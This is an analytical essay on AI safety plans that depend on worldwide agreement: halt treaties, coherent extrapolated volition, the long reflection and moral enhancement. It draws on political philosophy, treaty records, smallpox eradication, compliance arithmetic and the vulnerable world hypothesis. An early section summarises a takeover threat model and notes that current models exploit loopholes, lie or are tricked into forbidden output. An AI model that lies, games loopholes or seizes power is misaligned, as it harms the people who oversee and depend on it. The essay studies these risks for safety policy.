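# Judging AI safety strategies that depend on unprecedented global value consensus

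## What these strategies are and what kinds of agreement they need

An AI safety strategy is a plan for developing advanced artificial intelligence without a catastrophe. Most such plans consist of technical work on the systems or rules for the companies that build them. A few are consensus-dependent strategies, which fail or lose most of their usefulness unless nearly every government accepts the same restriction, or people's values converge or improve on an unprecedented scale. The alternative is a disagreement-tolerant strategy, which should work even while the parties' values conflict.

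A "global consensus" has to be defined before anyone can say how likely it is. It could mean that everyone shares a view of the good life, which has never happened. It could also mean only that two great powers sign an agreement, as great powers have often done, and that other countries don't object.

### Why one careless developer could matter to everyone

Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and several companies openly say they want to build it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that this is dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about such systems. They point out that an automated training process sets the billions of numbers that determine how a modern AI system behaves,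 so engineers can't directly give it a particular goal. Developers also fail at easier versions of this task. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models sometimes exploit loopholes or lie despite their developers' efforts. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might permanently disempower humanity, whoever built it.

This last step makes the safety problem worldwide. If Scher and colleagues are right, a developer that cuts corners on superintelligence endangers even careful people on other continents, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer able to build it. A pause by only the careful developers would therefore delay the danger briefly. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the pact elsewhere, they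 guess the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

A reader could dispute several steps in this argument, such as the claim that a superintelligence would have dangerous goals, or that a single one could overpower a world full of other capable systems and forewarned governments. Anyone who thinks defenders could contain a rogue system has much less need for a worldwide condition. Scher and colleagues accept that experts differ, and note that many put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. They reply that this is already far more risk than governments tolerate from nuclear power or anything else.

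People who accept the argument, or who worry more generally about irreversible mistakes, have proposed four plans that all depend in some way on consensus.

- Under a halt agreement, states would stop the development of superintelligence until stated conditions hold. In Scher and colleagues' version the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training and keeps watch over the specialised chips that training requires.
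- Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is a goal for a superintelligence: to act on what humanity would want in common if it knew more and thought better. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, trace it to an assumption they doubt, that rational people with enough time and information would end up with a single ethics.
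- The long reflection is a proposed long period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what is of value. The philosopher William MacAskill has spoken of ten thousand years in one interview and a million in another, as MichaelA records in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020).
- Moral enhancement would use drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means to make people more altruistic and more just. Its defenders think that human moral psychology, which evolved in small groups, is a poor match for technologies with which a few people can harm millions.

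### From shared values to mere acquiescence

Value consensus is agreement on what is good or right. Agreement on action is agreement to follow a rule or policy, whatever each party's reasons. Political philosophers and lawyers have made finer distinctions, and five kinds of agreement are worth distinguishing.

The deepest kind of agreement is on ultimate values, where the parties hold the same view of what finally matters and draw their conclusions from it. A monastery may have this, but John Rawls, the American political philosopher, thought that a free country never would. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he argued that people under free institutions keep arriving at different religions and philosophies, and that only the oppressive use of state power could hold them all to one. He was generalising from the history of constitutional democracies since the Reformation, which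 doesn't prove the claim, but anyone whose plan needs the whole planet to share ultimate values has to explain why his argument does not apply.

Rawls himself hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which the parties endorse the same principles, each from within its own moral or religious doctrine. His model case has three parties. A religious group accepts the basic liberties because its account of faith leads to toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill accepts them as part of a general philosophy of freedom. The third party has no general philosophy and finds the political values sufficient in themselves. Because all three accept the principles on moral grounds, Rawls expected each to keep supporting them even if it became strong enough to impose its own views, and he treated surviving such a shift of power as the test of an overlapping consensus.

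Rawls added that agreement on principles is useless unless the parties also agree on how to weigh evidence when they apply them. Two governments could sincerely agree that nobody should build unsafe AI, but their agreement would achieve nothing if they disagreed about what would show a system to be unsafe.

Judges who disagree about liberty and equality still have to decide cases quickly, and mostly they manage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), explains that they do this through incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a rule or an outcome but not on the reasons for it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems, or think some obscure plant may yield a medicine. When such people get stuck on an abstraction, Sunstein wrote in *Incompletely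 Theorized Agreements* (1995), they move to something more particular. Rawls had been more interested in the opposite possibility, that people who disagree about particulars might agree on abstractions.

Sunstein counted agreement on a principle without agreement on what it entails as another kind of incompletely theorized agreement. For example, nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but they disagree about abortion. Someone else then has to decide later what the principle entails, often someone who took no part in the original agreement.

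A modus vivendi is a truce that rests on the balance of power. Rawls's example is a treaty between two states with opposed aims, which each keeps only while doing so serves its interests. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants could tolerate one another only on these terms. Both held that a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy, so toleration would end wherever one side came to dominate. Others think better of such truces than Rawls does. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) challenges the claim that they are inherently unstable and faults Rawls for too narrow an account of what self-interested reasoning can support. The philosopher John Gray, whom Ferrara quotes, treats the search for terms of peace among different ways of life as a liberal project in its own right.

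Acquiescence is the shallowest kind of agreement. A party that acquiesces does not resist the rule, but has neither endorsed it nor bargained over it. Leibo and colleagues describe people who act as if they agreed with a rule because the court's procedure seems legitimate to them, because the state will enforce it, or out of habit, though they disagree as much as ever. One of their examples is the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States after 1954. A plan can rely on acquiescence for a long time if the people who only acquiesce lack the means to wreck it.

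### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Different parties can give different kinds of agreement to the same text. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Paris on 10 December 1948. According to the United Nations library in Geneva, a committee had spent 81 meetings on the draft and discussed 168 amendments. The United Nations voting record (1948) lists 48 states in favour and none against. Eight abstained: the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Honduras and Yemen did not vote.

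South Africa, where a government committed to apartheid had just come to power, abstained over the provisions on racial discrimination (EBSCO). Saudi Arabia disputed the equality of men and women (Malay Mail, 2023) and regarded the Declaration as anti-Islamic (History Today, *The UN Declaration of Human Rights*). The communist states came from a tradition that distrusted declarations of rights in general. Goodale's *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary* describes how critics at the time, particularly on the left, saw the rights of man as an eighteenth-century relic and an underpinning of capitalism. This explains some of the communist states' distance from the Declaration, though not each delegation's vote. More time for drafting would probably not have helped, at least in the South African and Saudi cases, because those governments rejected a value at the centre of the document.

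The supporters did not share a philosophy either. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who contributed to the drafting, recalled in *Man and the State* (1951) that people of sharply opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights, in the Catholic Herald's wording, "providing we are not asked why". He added that the dispute begins with the "why". Maritain thought his own justification of the rights was the true one, but saw no reason why that should keep him from agreeing on the list with people who thought the same of theirs.

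For those who agreed on these terms, the Declaration was an incompletely theorized agreement of the abstract sort, which left open the grounds of the rights and much of their application. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, regards agreement on abstract formulations as crucial to making constitutions, and the Declaration resembles a constitution in this respect. Whether it was also an overlapping consensus is harder to tell. Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, supposed that a genuine international consensus on human rights would be something like one, with each civilisation justifying the norms from its own deepest beliefs. A vote cannot establish this, because a government that cares only about its reputation votes the same way as one with a moral conviction. The eight abstainers acquiesced, letting the text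 pass without endorsing it.

The Declaration was not a treaty and bound nobody. *With the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and the Union of South Africa*, on Butterflies and Wheels, reproduces the New York Times report of the vote. The report described the Declaration as the first part of a three-part bill of rights, with a binding treaty and the means of carrying it out still to come. The General Assembly did not adopt the treaties until 1966. Many peoples also had no seat in the Assembly. Four of the 58 member states were African, including South Africa.

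Another objection is that people who disagree about the reasons for a rule may not really agree on the rule itself. If one government understands freedom as protection from the state and another as something the state provides, they may have accepted different rules by signing the same text. This objection has considerable force against a text as general as the Declaration. It has very little against Sunstein's example of a 60-mile-per-hour speed limit, which drivers can read in only one way whatever they think about punishment or the state.

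### Mistaking one kind of agreement for another

Some of the pessimism about worldwide plans comes from reading them as demands for shared values, when they need only agreement on action. People could agree to a halt without first settling what humanity's future is for. Scher and colleagues, whose main concern is misaligned AI, note that others may support a halt without sharing that concern. One government might fear mass unemployment, another biological weapons, and another a rival's military advantage. A halt would still require a great deal of them, because they would have to comply with the same limits and accept the common rules of evidence that Rawls insisted on, so that each could tell whether the others were complying.

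Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, made the corresponding case for AI policy on a smaller scale. They were concerned that researchers working on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, seemed to be drifting apart from those working on the long-run dangers of far more capable systems. They proposed that the two groups use Sunstein's device and cooperate on particular policies while keeping their separate reasons. For example, researchers may support the same norms of caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse, some because of criminals and disinformation, and others because they expect the open development of advanced AI to become dangerous in time. Stix and Maas meant the device for cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent, and they acknowledged that some would deny the urgency.

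Stix and Maas draw their evidence from history. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 fixed a caricature of the field in people's minds, and researchers missed a chance to engage politicians. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s did better by keeping to concrete policy goals and cultivating officials and Soviet colleagues, and they helped prepare the 1972 treaty. Stix and Maas show that people can work together on policy without first arguing about their ultimate concerns. But a handful of illustrative cases cannot show how often a united front succeeds, and researchers who all want responsible AI policy are far easier to bring together than rival states.

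Stix and Maas also describe the drawbacks of this kind of agreement. Since nobody has examined the underlying disagreement, nobody knows where the agreement will fail when AI changes. A quick deal on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a better one. Careless drafting can also produce a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which everyone can accept but rules nothing out. They consider this the worst result, because the parties have stopped discussing their principles and still have no policy.

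People also make the reverse mistake of taking agreement on action, or on wording, for agreement on values. Some have done this with the Declaration itself. While it was being drafted, UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, surveyed thinkers on the philosophy of human rights. Half a century later, scholars were citing the survey as proof that the principles were present in every culture. Goodale searched the archives and found 22 responses beyond the 30 that UNESCO had printed, as well as a number of substantive refusals to take part. He judges the claim of universality implausible. People had accepted a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why, and later readers assumed they shared the same reasons.

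Some AI plans invite the same error. MacAskill presents the long reflection as an aim that people with many different values could support, since it commits them to little beyond waiting and thinking. But he also says that the case for it depends on taking moral uncertainty very seriously, and someone who believes they already know the truth may see no reason to wait. CEV can seem to need even less agreement, because it does not require living people to agree on their values at all. But it gives a superintelligence something to act on only to the extent that their improved wishes would coincide.

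Gaps in an agreement are also more dangerous in some of these plans than in court. When judges leave the grounds of a rule unstated, later judges work them out case by case, and a legislature can often overrule them. A superintelligence given general instructions would settle the gaps itself, possibly permanently. Parties who could accept an open question under human institutions would therefore have good reason to fight over it before handing it to a machine.

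### Five questions about a required agreement

The same five questions apply to any plan that depends on agreement. The answers often differ greatly from what the plan's name suggests.

1. *About what?* The object may be an ultimate value, a principle, a policy or a single decision. A cap on the computing power that goes into training an AI system is narrow enough for inspectors to check. "Safe AI" is not.
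2. *Among whom?* Few plans need every living person, or even every state. What matters is the decisive coalition, the smallest set of parties whose agreement is enough for the plan to work, given what they can do about the rest. Scher and colleagues believe that a determined coalition under the United States and China could draw in most other countries and suppress dangerous development in the remainder.
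3. *How deep?* Acquiescence may be enough from a country with no advanced AI industry. From a country able to build superintelligence on its own it is worth much less, and Rawls's test applies: what would this party do if it became strong enough to ignore the others?
4. *By when?* A moral change that takes two centuries does nothing about a technology that arrives in ten years. Delay can also make the agreement itself harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect verification to become more difficult as hardware spreads and supply chains loosen.
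5. *For how long?* The supporters of the Declaration had to hold together for one night. A halt would have to last until someone solved the safety problem, possibly for decades, and ending it may take an agreement of its own: the public statement of 2025 that Scher and colleagues cite would keep superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. A long reflection would have to last for thousands of years. A modus vivendi might survive a decade in which the balance of power barely moves, but it is hard to see how one could survive ten thousand years.

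## How many parties must agree, and what one refusal costs

If 99 percent of the world's roughly 190 states support a ban, about two do not. Sometimes this hardly matters. Two small countries that keep burning coal make little difference to the climate. But if two states keep building something that could kill everyone, the other 188 are not much safer than before the ban.

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods into five types by what the outcome depends on. These goods benefit every country, including those that contributed nothing, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces the five types.

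| Type | What supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Defence against asteroids | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all countries' efforts | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
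| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, once enough countries take part |

A country that refuses to coordinate mostly hurts itself. Nobody had to force Sweden to switch to driving on the right in 1967. It did so to reduce accidents, as Barrett notes in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Asteroid defence can succeed despite any number of refusals if one capable country does the job. When a good depends on countries' combined efforts, the harm from a refusal depends on the size of the refuser. Anomaly (2009) points out in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate significantly. A weakest-link good is lost if any country fails.

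Mutual restraint is harder to classify because the harm from one violation varies. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945, so the world has so far survived those failures of non-proliferation. A halt on superintelligence would also depend on mutual restraint, but if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, the first serious violation might be fatal. One party could then ruin the halt, as with a weakest-link good, and many parties would be tempted to cheat. Other parts of AI safety require less agreement. Grace classes the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe as a single best effort, which some government would probably attempt out of self-interest if it were not racing the others.

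### Smallpox

A disease dies out in a country once enough people are immune that each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives the standard formula. If one case would infect R₀ people in a population with no immunity, the country must immunise a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of its people. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the threshold is about 83 percent. A country can therefore eliminate the disease even if many of its citizens refuse vaccination, but a single country's refusal can prevent global eradication, because every country must pass the threshold. Coverage of 95 percent in one country does not make up for 60 percent in another.

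Smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967 and was gone ten years later. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods estimates the benefits of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, most of it in poor countries. The United States, long free of the disease, saved about $150 million a year because it no longer had to vaccinate. The ratio of benefits to costs is 459 to 1 if the costs include only the roughly $98 million of international assistance. That ratio leaves out what the affected countries spent themselves, and in *Global Disease Eradication* Barrett gives 90 to 1.

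The incentives also improved as the campaign went on. While smallpox circulated abroad, a country that had eliminated it at home had to keep vaccinating against imported cases. That expense would end for good once the last country eliminated the disease. Each government therefore had a reason to do its part provided the others did theirs, which makes eradication a coordination problem. The last country might not have the same incentive with other diseases. In Barrett's model, success elsewhere also lowers that country's risk of importing infections, so its government may settle for partial control, even though this deprives everyone else of eradication.

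Even with these incentives, the campaign nearly failed. The members of the World Health Organization approved its initial budget by only two votes, and for the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash, though some countries couldn't have eliminated the disease without help. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds the shortage of money surprising, because in theory the donors had little reason to free-ride. Health workers did find that they needed less than mass vaccination. Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, recalls that the campaign in West and Central Africa switched after a year and a half to finding and containing outbreaks, and still reached zero cases on time and under budget.

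Restraint lacks most of these advantages. The last country to join the smallpox campaign gained by joining, but the last country still developing a powerful technology has no competitors and may gain more than ever by continuing. This holds only for a government that thinks it can control the technology. To a government that expected superintelligence to kill its own citizens, a halt would look much more like smallpox eradication. Smallpox workers could also try again after a failure, because a missed outbreak led to deaths but didn't end the campaign.

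### The arithmetic of compliance

Suppose a plan fails if any of n parties breaks the agreement, and each party complies in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that no party defects over t years is p^(nt), because all n parties must comply in each of the t years.

If p = 0.99, ten parties have about a 37 percent chance of all complying for ten years, and two parties have about an 82 percent chance. Over thirty years, the chances fall to about 5 percent and 55 percent. A high average doesn't help much if one party is unreliable. If nine parties never defect and the tenth complies with probability 0.9 each year, the average is still 0.99, but the chance that all ten comply for ten years is only 35 percent.

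Inspection can make up for a lot of unreliability. If inspectors catch nine defections in ten early enough to stop them, the ten-party figure rises from 37 to about 90 percent. Persuasion alone would have to raise every party's reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent a year to achieve the same result. Nobody has measured this reliability for a halt on superintelligence, so these figures show only how sharply the result depends on the number of parties and on catching violators.

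Real governments do not decide independently, since they follow the same events and watch one another. In the extreme case, all ten stay or leave together, still with a 1 percent chance of leaving each year. The ten then count as one party, with about a 90 percent chance of staying for the whole decade, though any departure means losing all ten at once.

Shared events can also change p itself. After a frightening accident, every government might become more careful, and at p = 0.999 ten parties would again have about a 90 percent chance of lasting the decade. A shared rival could lead allies to hold together, or it could make them all want to leave the agreement because they fear the rival is getting ahead. If p fell from 0.99 to 0.9 for everyone in one year of the ten, the chance of lasting the decade would drop to about 14 percent.

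One defection may also set off others. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, Australia declined too and Canada hesitated before ratifying. Barrett thinks the American decision influenced both. Imitation cannot cause the first defection, but it undermines the 90 percent figure for inspection, because inspectors who could stop one violator may face four at once. A government that expects many others to leave also has a reason to leave early.

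### When well-meaning parties act alone

A party with good intentions can also act against the judgment of the others. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups whose members all want the common good, disagree about whether some action would serve it, and can each take the action alone. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides in favour and the planet cools. Under this "unilateralist’s curse", the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and if the action is harmful, that member is the one who has most overestimated its value.

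In their model, the action has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it as V plus a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. When V is negative, a single agent wrongly acts with probability q = 1 − F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This has the same form as the compliance formula, except that the failures come from honest error instead of bad faith.

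If the true value of acting is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will wrongly act about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts rises to about 50 percent with four agents and about 97 percent with twenty. The errors are independent in this model, but governments that rely on the same experts will often make the same mistake. A lone optimist is therefore less likely than these figures suggest, but a majority can more easily be wrong together.

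The curse also works in reverse. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, the most pessimistic signatory decides whether it does. With the same errors in judgement, a treaty whose true value was +1 would have a 97 percent chance of losing at least one of twenty ratifications. A worldwide ban that requires unanimous ratification can therefore be blocked at the start by one government that is too pessimistic about the treaty, or broken later by one that is too optimistic about the technology.

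Bostrom and colleagues want agents in this position to become less likely to act alone. The agents can pool their evidence first, though people often still disagree, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share. They can also discount their own estimates, as a careful bidder at an auction bids below her estimate because winning suggests that she has overestimated. In one version of the model with two agents, each should act only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse is not a flaw in agents in general, since rational ones allow for it.

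Agents can also keep their opinions and leave the decision to a majority vote or an existing institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The following year, attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

Deferring to the group can also block good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and concede, in a passage quoted in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, that universal conformity might not have improved history on balance. But they reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that Ellsberg might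 have won a vote that included outsiders.

That second reply depends heavily on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who judged the project too dangerous and so never acquired the means. A vote among the companies able to build superintelligence would have this bias. The Ellsberg objection is also weaker where the action is irreversible, because a group that wrongly holds back can usually reconsider, although it loses the benefits of acting sooner.

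### Replacing unanimity with a decisive coalition

If a decisive coalition can coerce or pay the other parties who could wreck a plan, or deny them something they need, it does not require their free consent.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, used both coercion and payment. Rich countries had more to gain from it than poor ones, so amendments in 1990 compensated developing countries for the agreed extra cost of complying. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Anomaly explains that these applied once a quorum had signed, so each new member made staying out more expensive. The treaty could therefore start with a quorum and draw in other countries later. Manufacturers also had fairly cheap substitutes for the chemicals, which helped.

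Punishment works only if it hurts the violator and the punishers are better off carrying it out than letting the matter go. Barrett argues that these requirements conflict, because more severe punishments usually do more harm to the punishers as well, and that the problem gets worse as the number of parties grows. In many environmental agreements, the members punish a deserter by doing less themselves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this mechanism, which also hurts the remaining members. It would be perverse in a halt on superintelligence, because the other parties would punish a violator for resuming dangerous work by resuming it themselves.

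Trade sanctions avoid that absurdity. But in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), linking trade to a public good at best produces a coordination game, so governments still need some confidence that the others will cooperate. With payments, a holdout that knows it is indispensable can keep demanding more, and a government that expects a technology to bring it world dominance may refuse any amount.

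Controlling a scarce input can be the most effective of these methods, but only while the suppliers remain few and united and nobody finds a substitute. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and this has helped keep the number of nuclear states small. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose similarly relies on control of specialised AI chips.

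An agreement is more likely to hold if a small coalition can stop others from defecting. Suppose ten parties each comply with probability 0.99 a year, and two of them form a core that can stop nine out of ten defections by the other eight. The chance of a decade without an unstopped defection is then about 76 percent, compared with 37 percent without enforcement. Most of the remaining risk comes from the core members, because nobody can discipline them. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe states with enough resources and incentive to supply a public good whatever others do. They warn that such states may still drive one another into a race if they act separately.

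### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A coalition that controls fissile material can't stop people from building a weapon that doesn't need any. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not restrict materials this common. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would soon make the same discovery, and threats would not deter people who were willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterrable, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

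Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

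The strongest argument that a plan may need nearly everyone to comply is that if one person can cause the disaster, better average behaviour barely helps. Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause such a disaster even at great cost to themselves, might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers a new technology would require. He also argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unmonitored, including a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy.

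Superintelligence doesn't fit this picture as long as building it takes large numbers of specialised chips, because governments can hope to monitor the chips without monitoring private life. It would fit much better if small groups could one day build it with ordinary equipment. Bostrom also describes a vulnerability, which could arise from AI, where powerful states have strong incentives to do something destructive. That calls for an authority able to hold those states to an agreement, since monitoring citizens does little to address it.

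Bostrom considers a "High-tech Panopticon" to guard against individuals. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would classify what the wearer is doing, and officers would review anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

The main objection is that such a system could become a permanent catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He adds that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth these dangers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

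Waiting for clear evidence of danger before building the system would avoid some of the risk. Bostrom replies that construction would take years, while the warning might come only days or hours ahead. He suggests that governments could build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused, but admits that this would still make oppression more likely. That risk is especially serious because the system would have to cover every country, so dissidents would have nowhere to flee and no outside government could show that another way of living was possible.

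Near-universal compliance does not require near-universal agreement. Bostrom observes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose the necessary measures on everyone else in an emergency. No one else would have to consent, but everyone would depend on that government's judgement about what counts as an emergency and when it has ended.

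## What the record of global treaties shows

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but many of these settle small matters between two neighbours. Judging a worldwide plan requires a more relevant base rate, meaning how often something has happened among past cases of the same kind. People who quote a success rate for treaties may mean any of three base rates.

The conclusion rate is the share of serious proposals, including those abandoned in committee, that become signed treaties. The membership rate is the share of treaties open to every state that nearly every state joins. It excludes agreements such as a pact between Washington and Moscow, which is meant to have only two members. The effect rate is the share of treaties that change what their members do, counting only treaties for which someone can estimate what the members would have done otherwise.

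A plan that needs a signed treaty, nearly universal membership and a real change in behaviour has to succeed at all three stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a third of proposals become treaties, a third of those attract nearly every state, and half of those change behaviour. The plan then has a one in eighteen chance of success, or under 6 percent, compared with the 50 percent suggested by the last stage alone. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, yet the treaty has one of the worst measured records of any.

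The conclusion rate is the hardest to find because failed proposals leave few records. Signed treaties are listed in official registers, but a proposal that two ambassadors discussed and dropped may survive only in an archive. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. But nobody knows how many proposals those agreements came from. The conclusion rate would be three in four if there were 300 proposals, and one in ten if there were 2,250. Adding the failures that historians remember wouldn't produce a fair sample either, because those tend to be the dramatic ones.

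### Measuring whether treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by the global health lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to measure how often treaties work. Over ten years, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them, as the co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

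These studies measured things as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) and pooled the results by policy area. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

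Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Treaties with enforcement let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties from smaller negotiating forums also seemed to do better, perhaps because a text is weakened as more countries have to agree to it. The published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the comparisons of policy areas, enforcement and numbers of countries in advance, so the team did not pick these patterns out of the data afterwards.

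Studies found the largest effects around the time a treaty was signed, much smaller ones at ratification, and none when it came into legal force. Hoffman and Poirier think the negotiations themselves, with their publicity and contact between officials, may have more effect than the law. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A huge effect in a small, noisy study can have the same z-statistic as a trivial effect in an enormous one. These statistics are therefore better evidence of where researchers have detected effects than of how much treaties achieve. The 53 treaties are also a tiny and probably unusual part of the 250,000. Researchers study treaties that come with good data, and trade data is excellent because customs officers record trade every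 day. Poirier and Hoffman allow that many treaties in the other areas may simply lack rigorous study.

"Intended effect" is also a loose category. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gets credit for two of the largest intended effects on social outcomes, one of them a fall in child labour, though its negotiators were mainly concerned with tariffs. Human rights records, by contrast, can understate a treaty's effect, because monitors may look harder at a country once it has joined, which makes its record look worse even if conditions don't change.

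Governments choose which treaties to join, which can distort estimates of a treaty's effect. A treaty looks more effective than it is if its members already meant to comply, and less effective if the countries with the worst problems are the ones that join. Political scientists argued about this well before Hoffman's study. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to the political scientist Jana von Stein, accepts that selection bias is a problem but contends that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them. The same doubt applies to enforcement, because governments more readily accept penalties for breaking rules they already expect to follow.

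The largest gap in the evidence relevant to an AI agreement is in arms control. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the two-party treaties that limited US and Soviet missiles. Statisticians also have almost no events to count for a treaty against a weapon that nobody has used, and no non-members to compare with members for a treaty that every country has joined.

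The exception for trade has held up so far. A later analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization also finds that membership raises trade on average, though the estimates depend heavily on the method. One plausible reason is that a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reach a similar view of weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, which reviews cases from ancient bans on poison onwards. They find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, and that armies at war hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. Hoffman's study is good evidence against assuming that a signed treaty will work, but much weaker evidence about a treaty that powerful members are able and willing to enforce.

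### The Baruch Plan and the problem of going first

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace how the offer came about and why it failed. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks. By March 1946 a group of consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer had drafted a detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's fissionable raw material and run every dangerous plant itself, because the drafters thought inspection alone would be too weak. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed.

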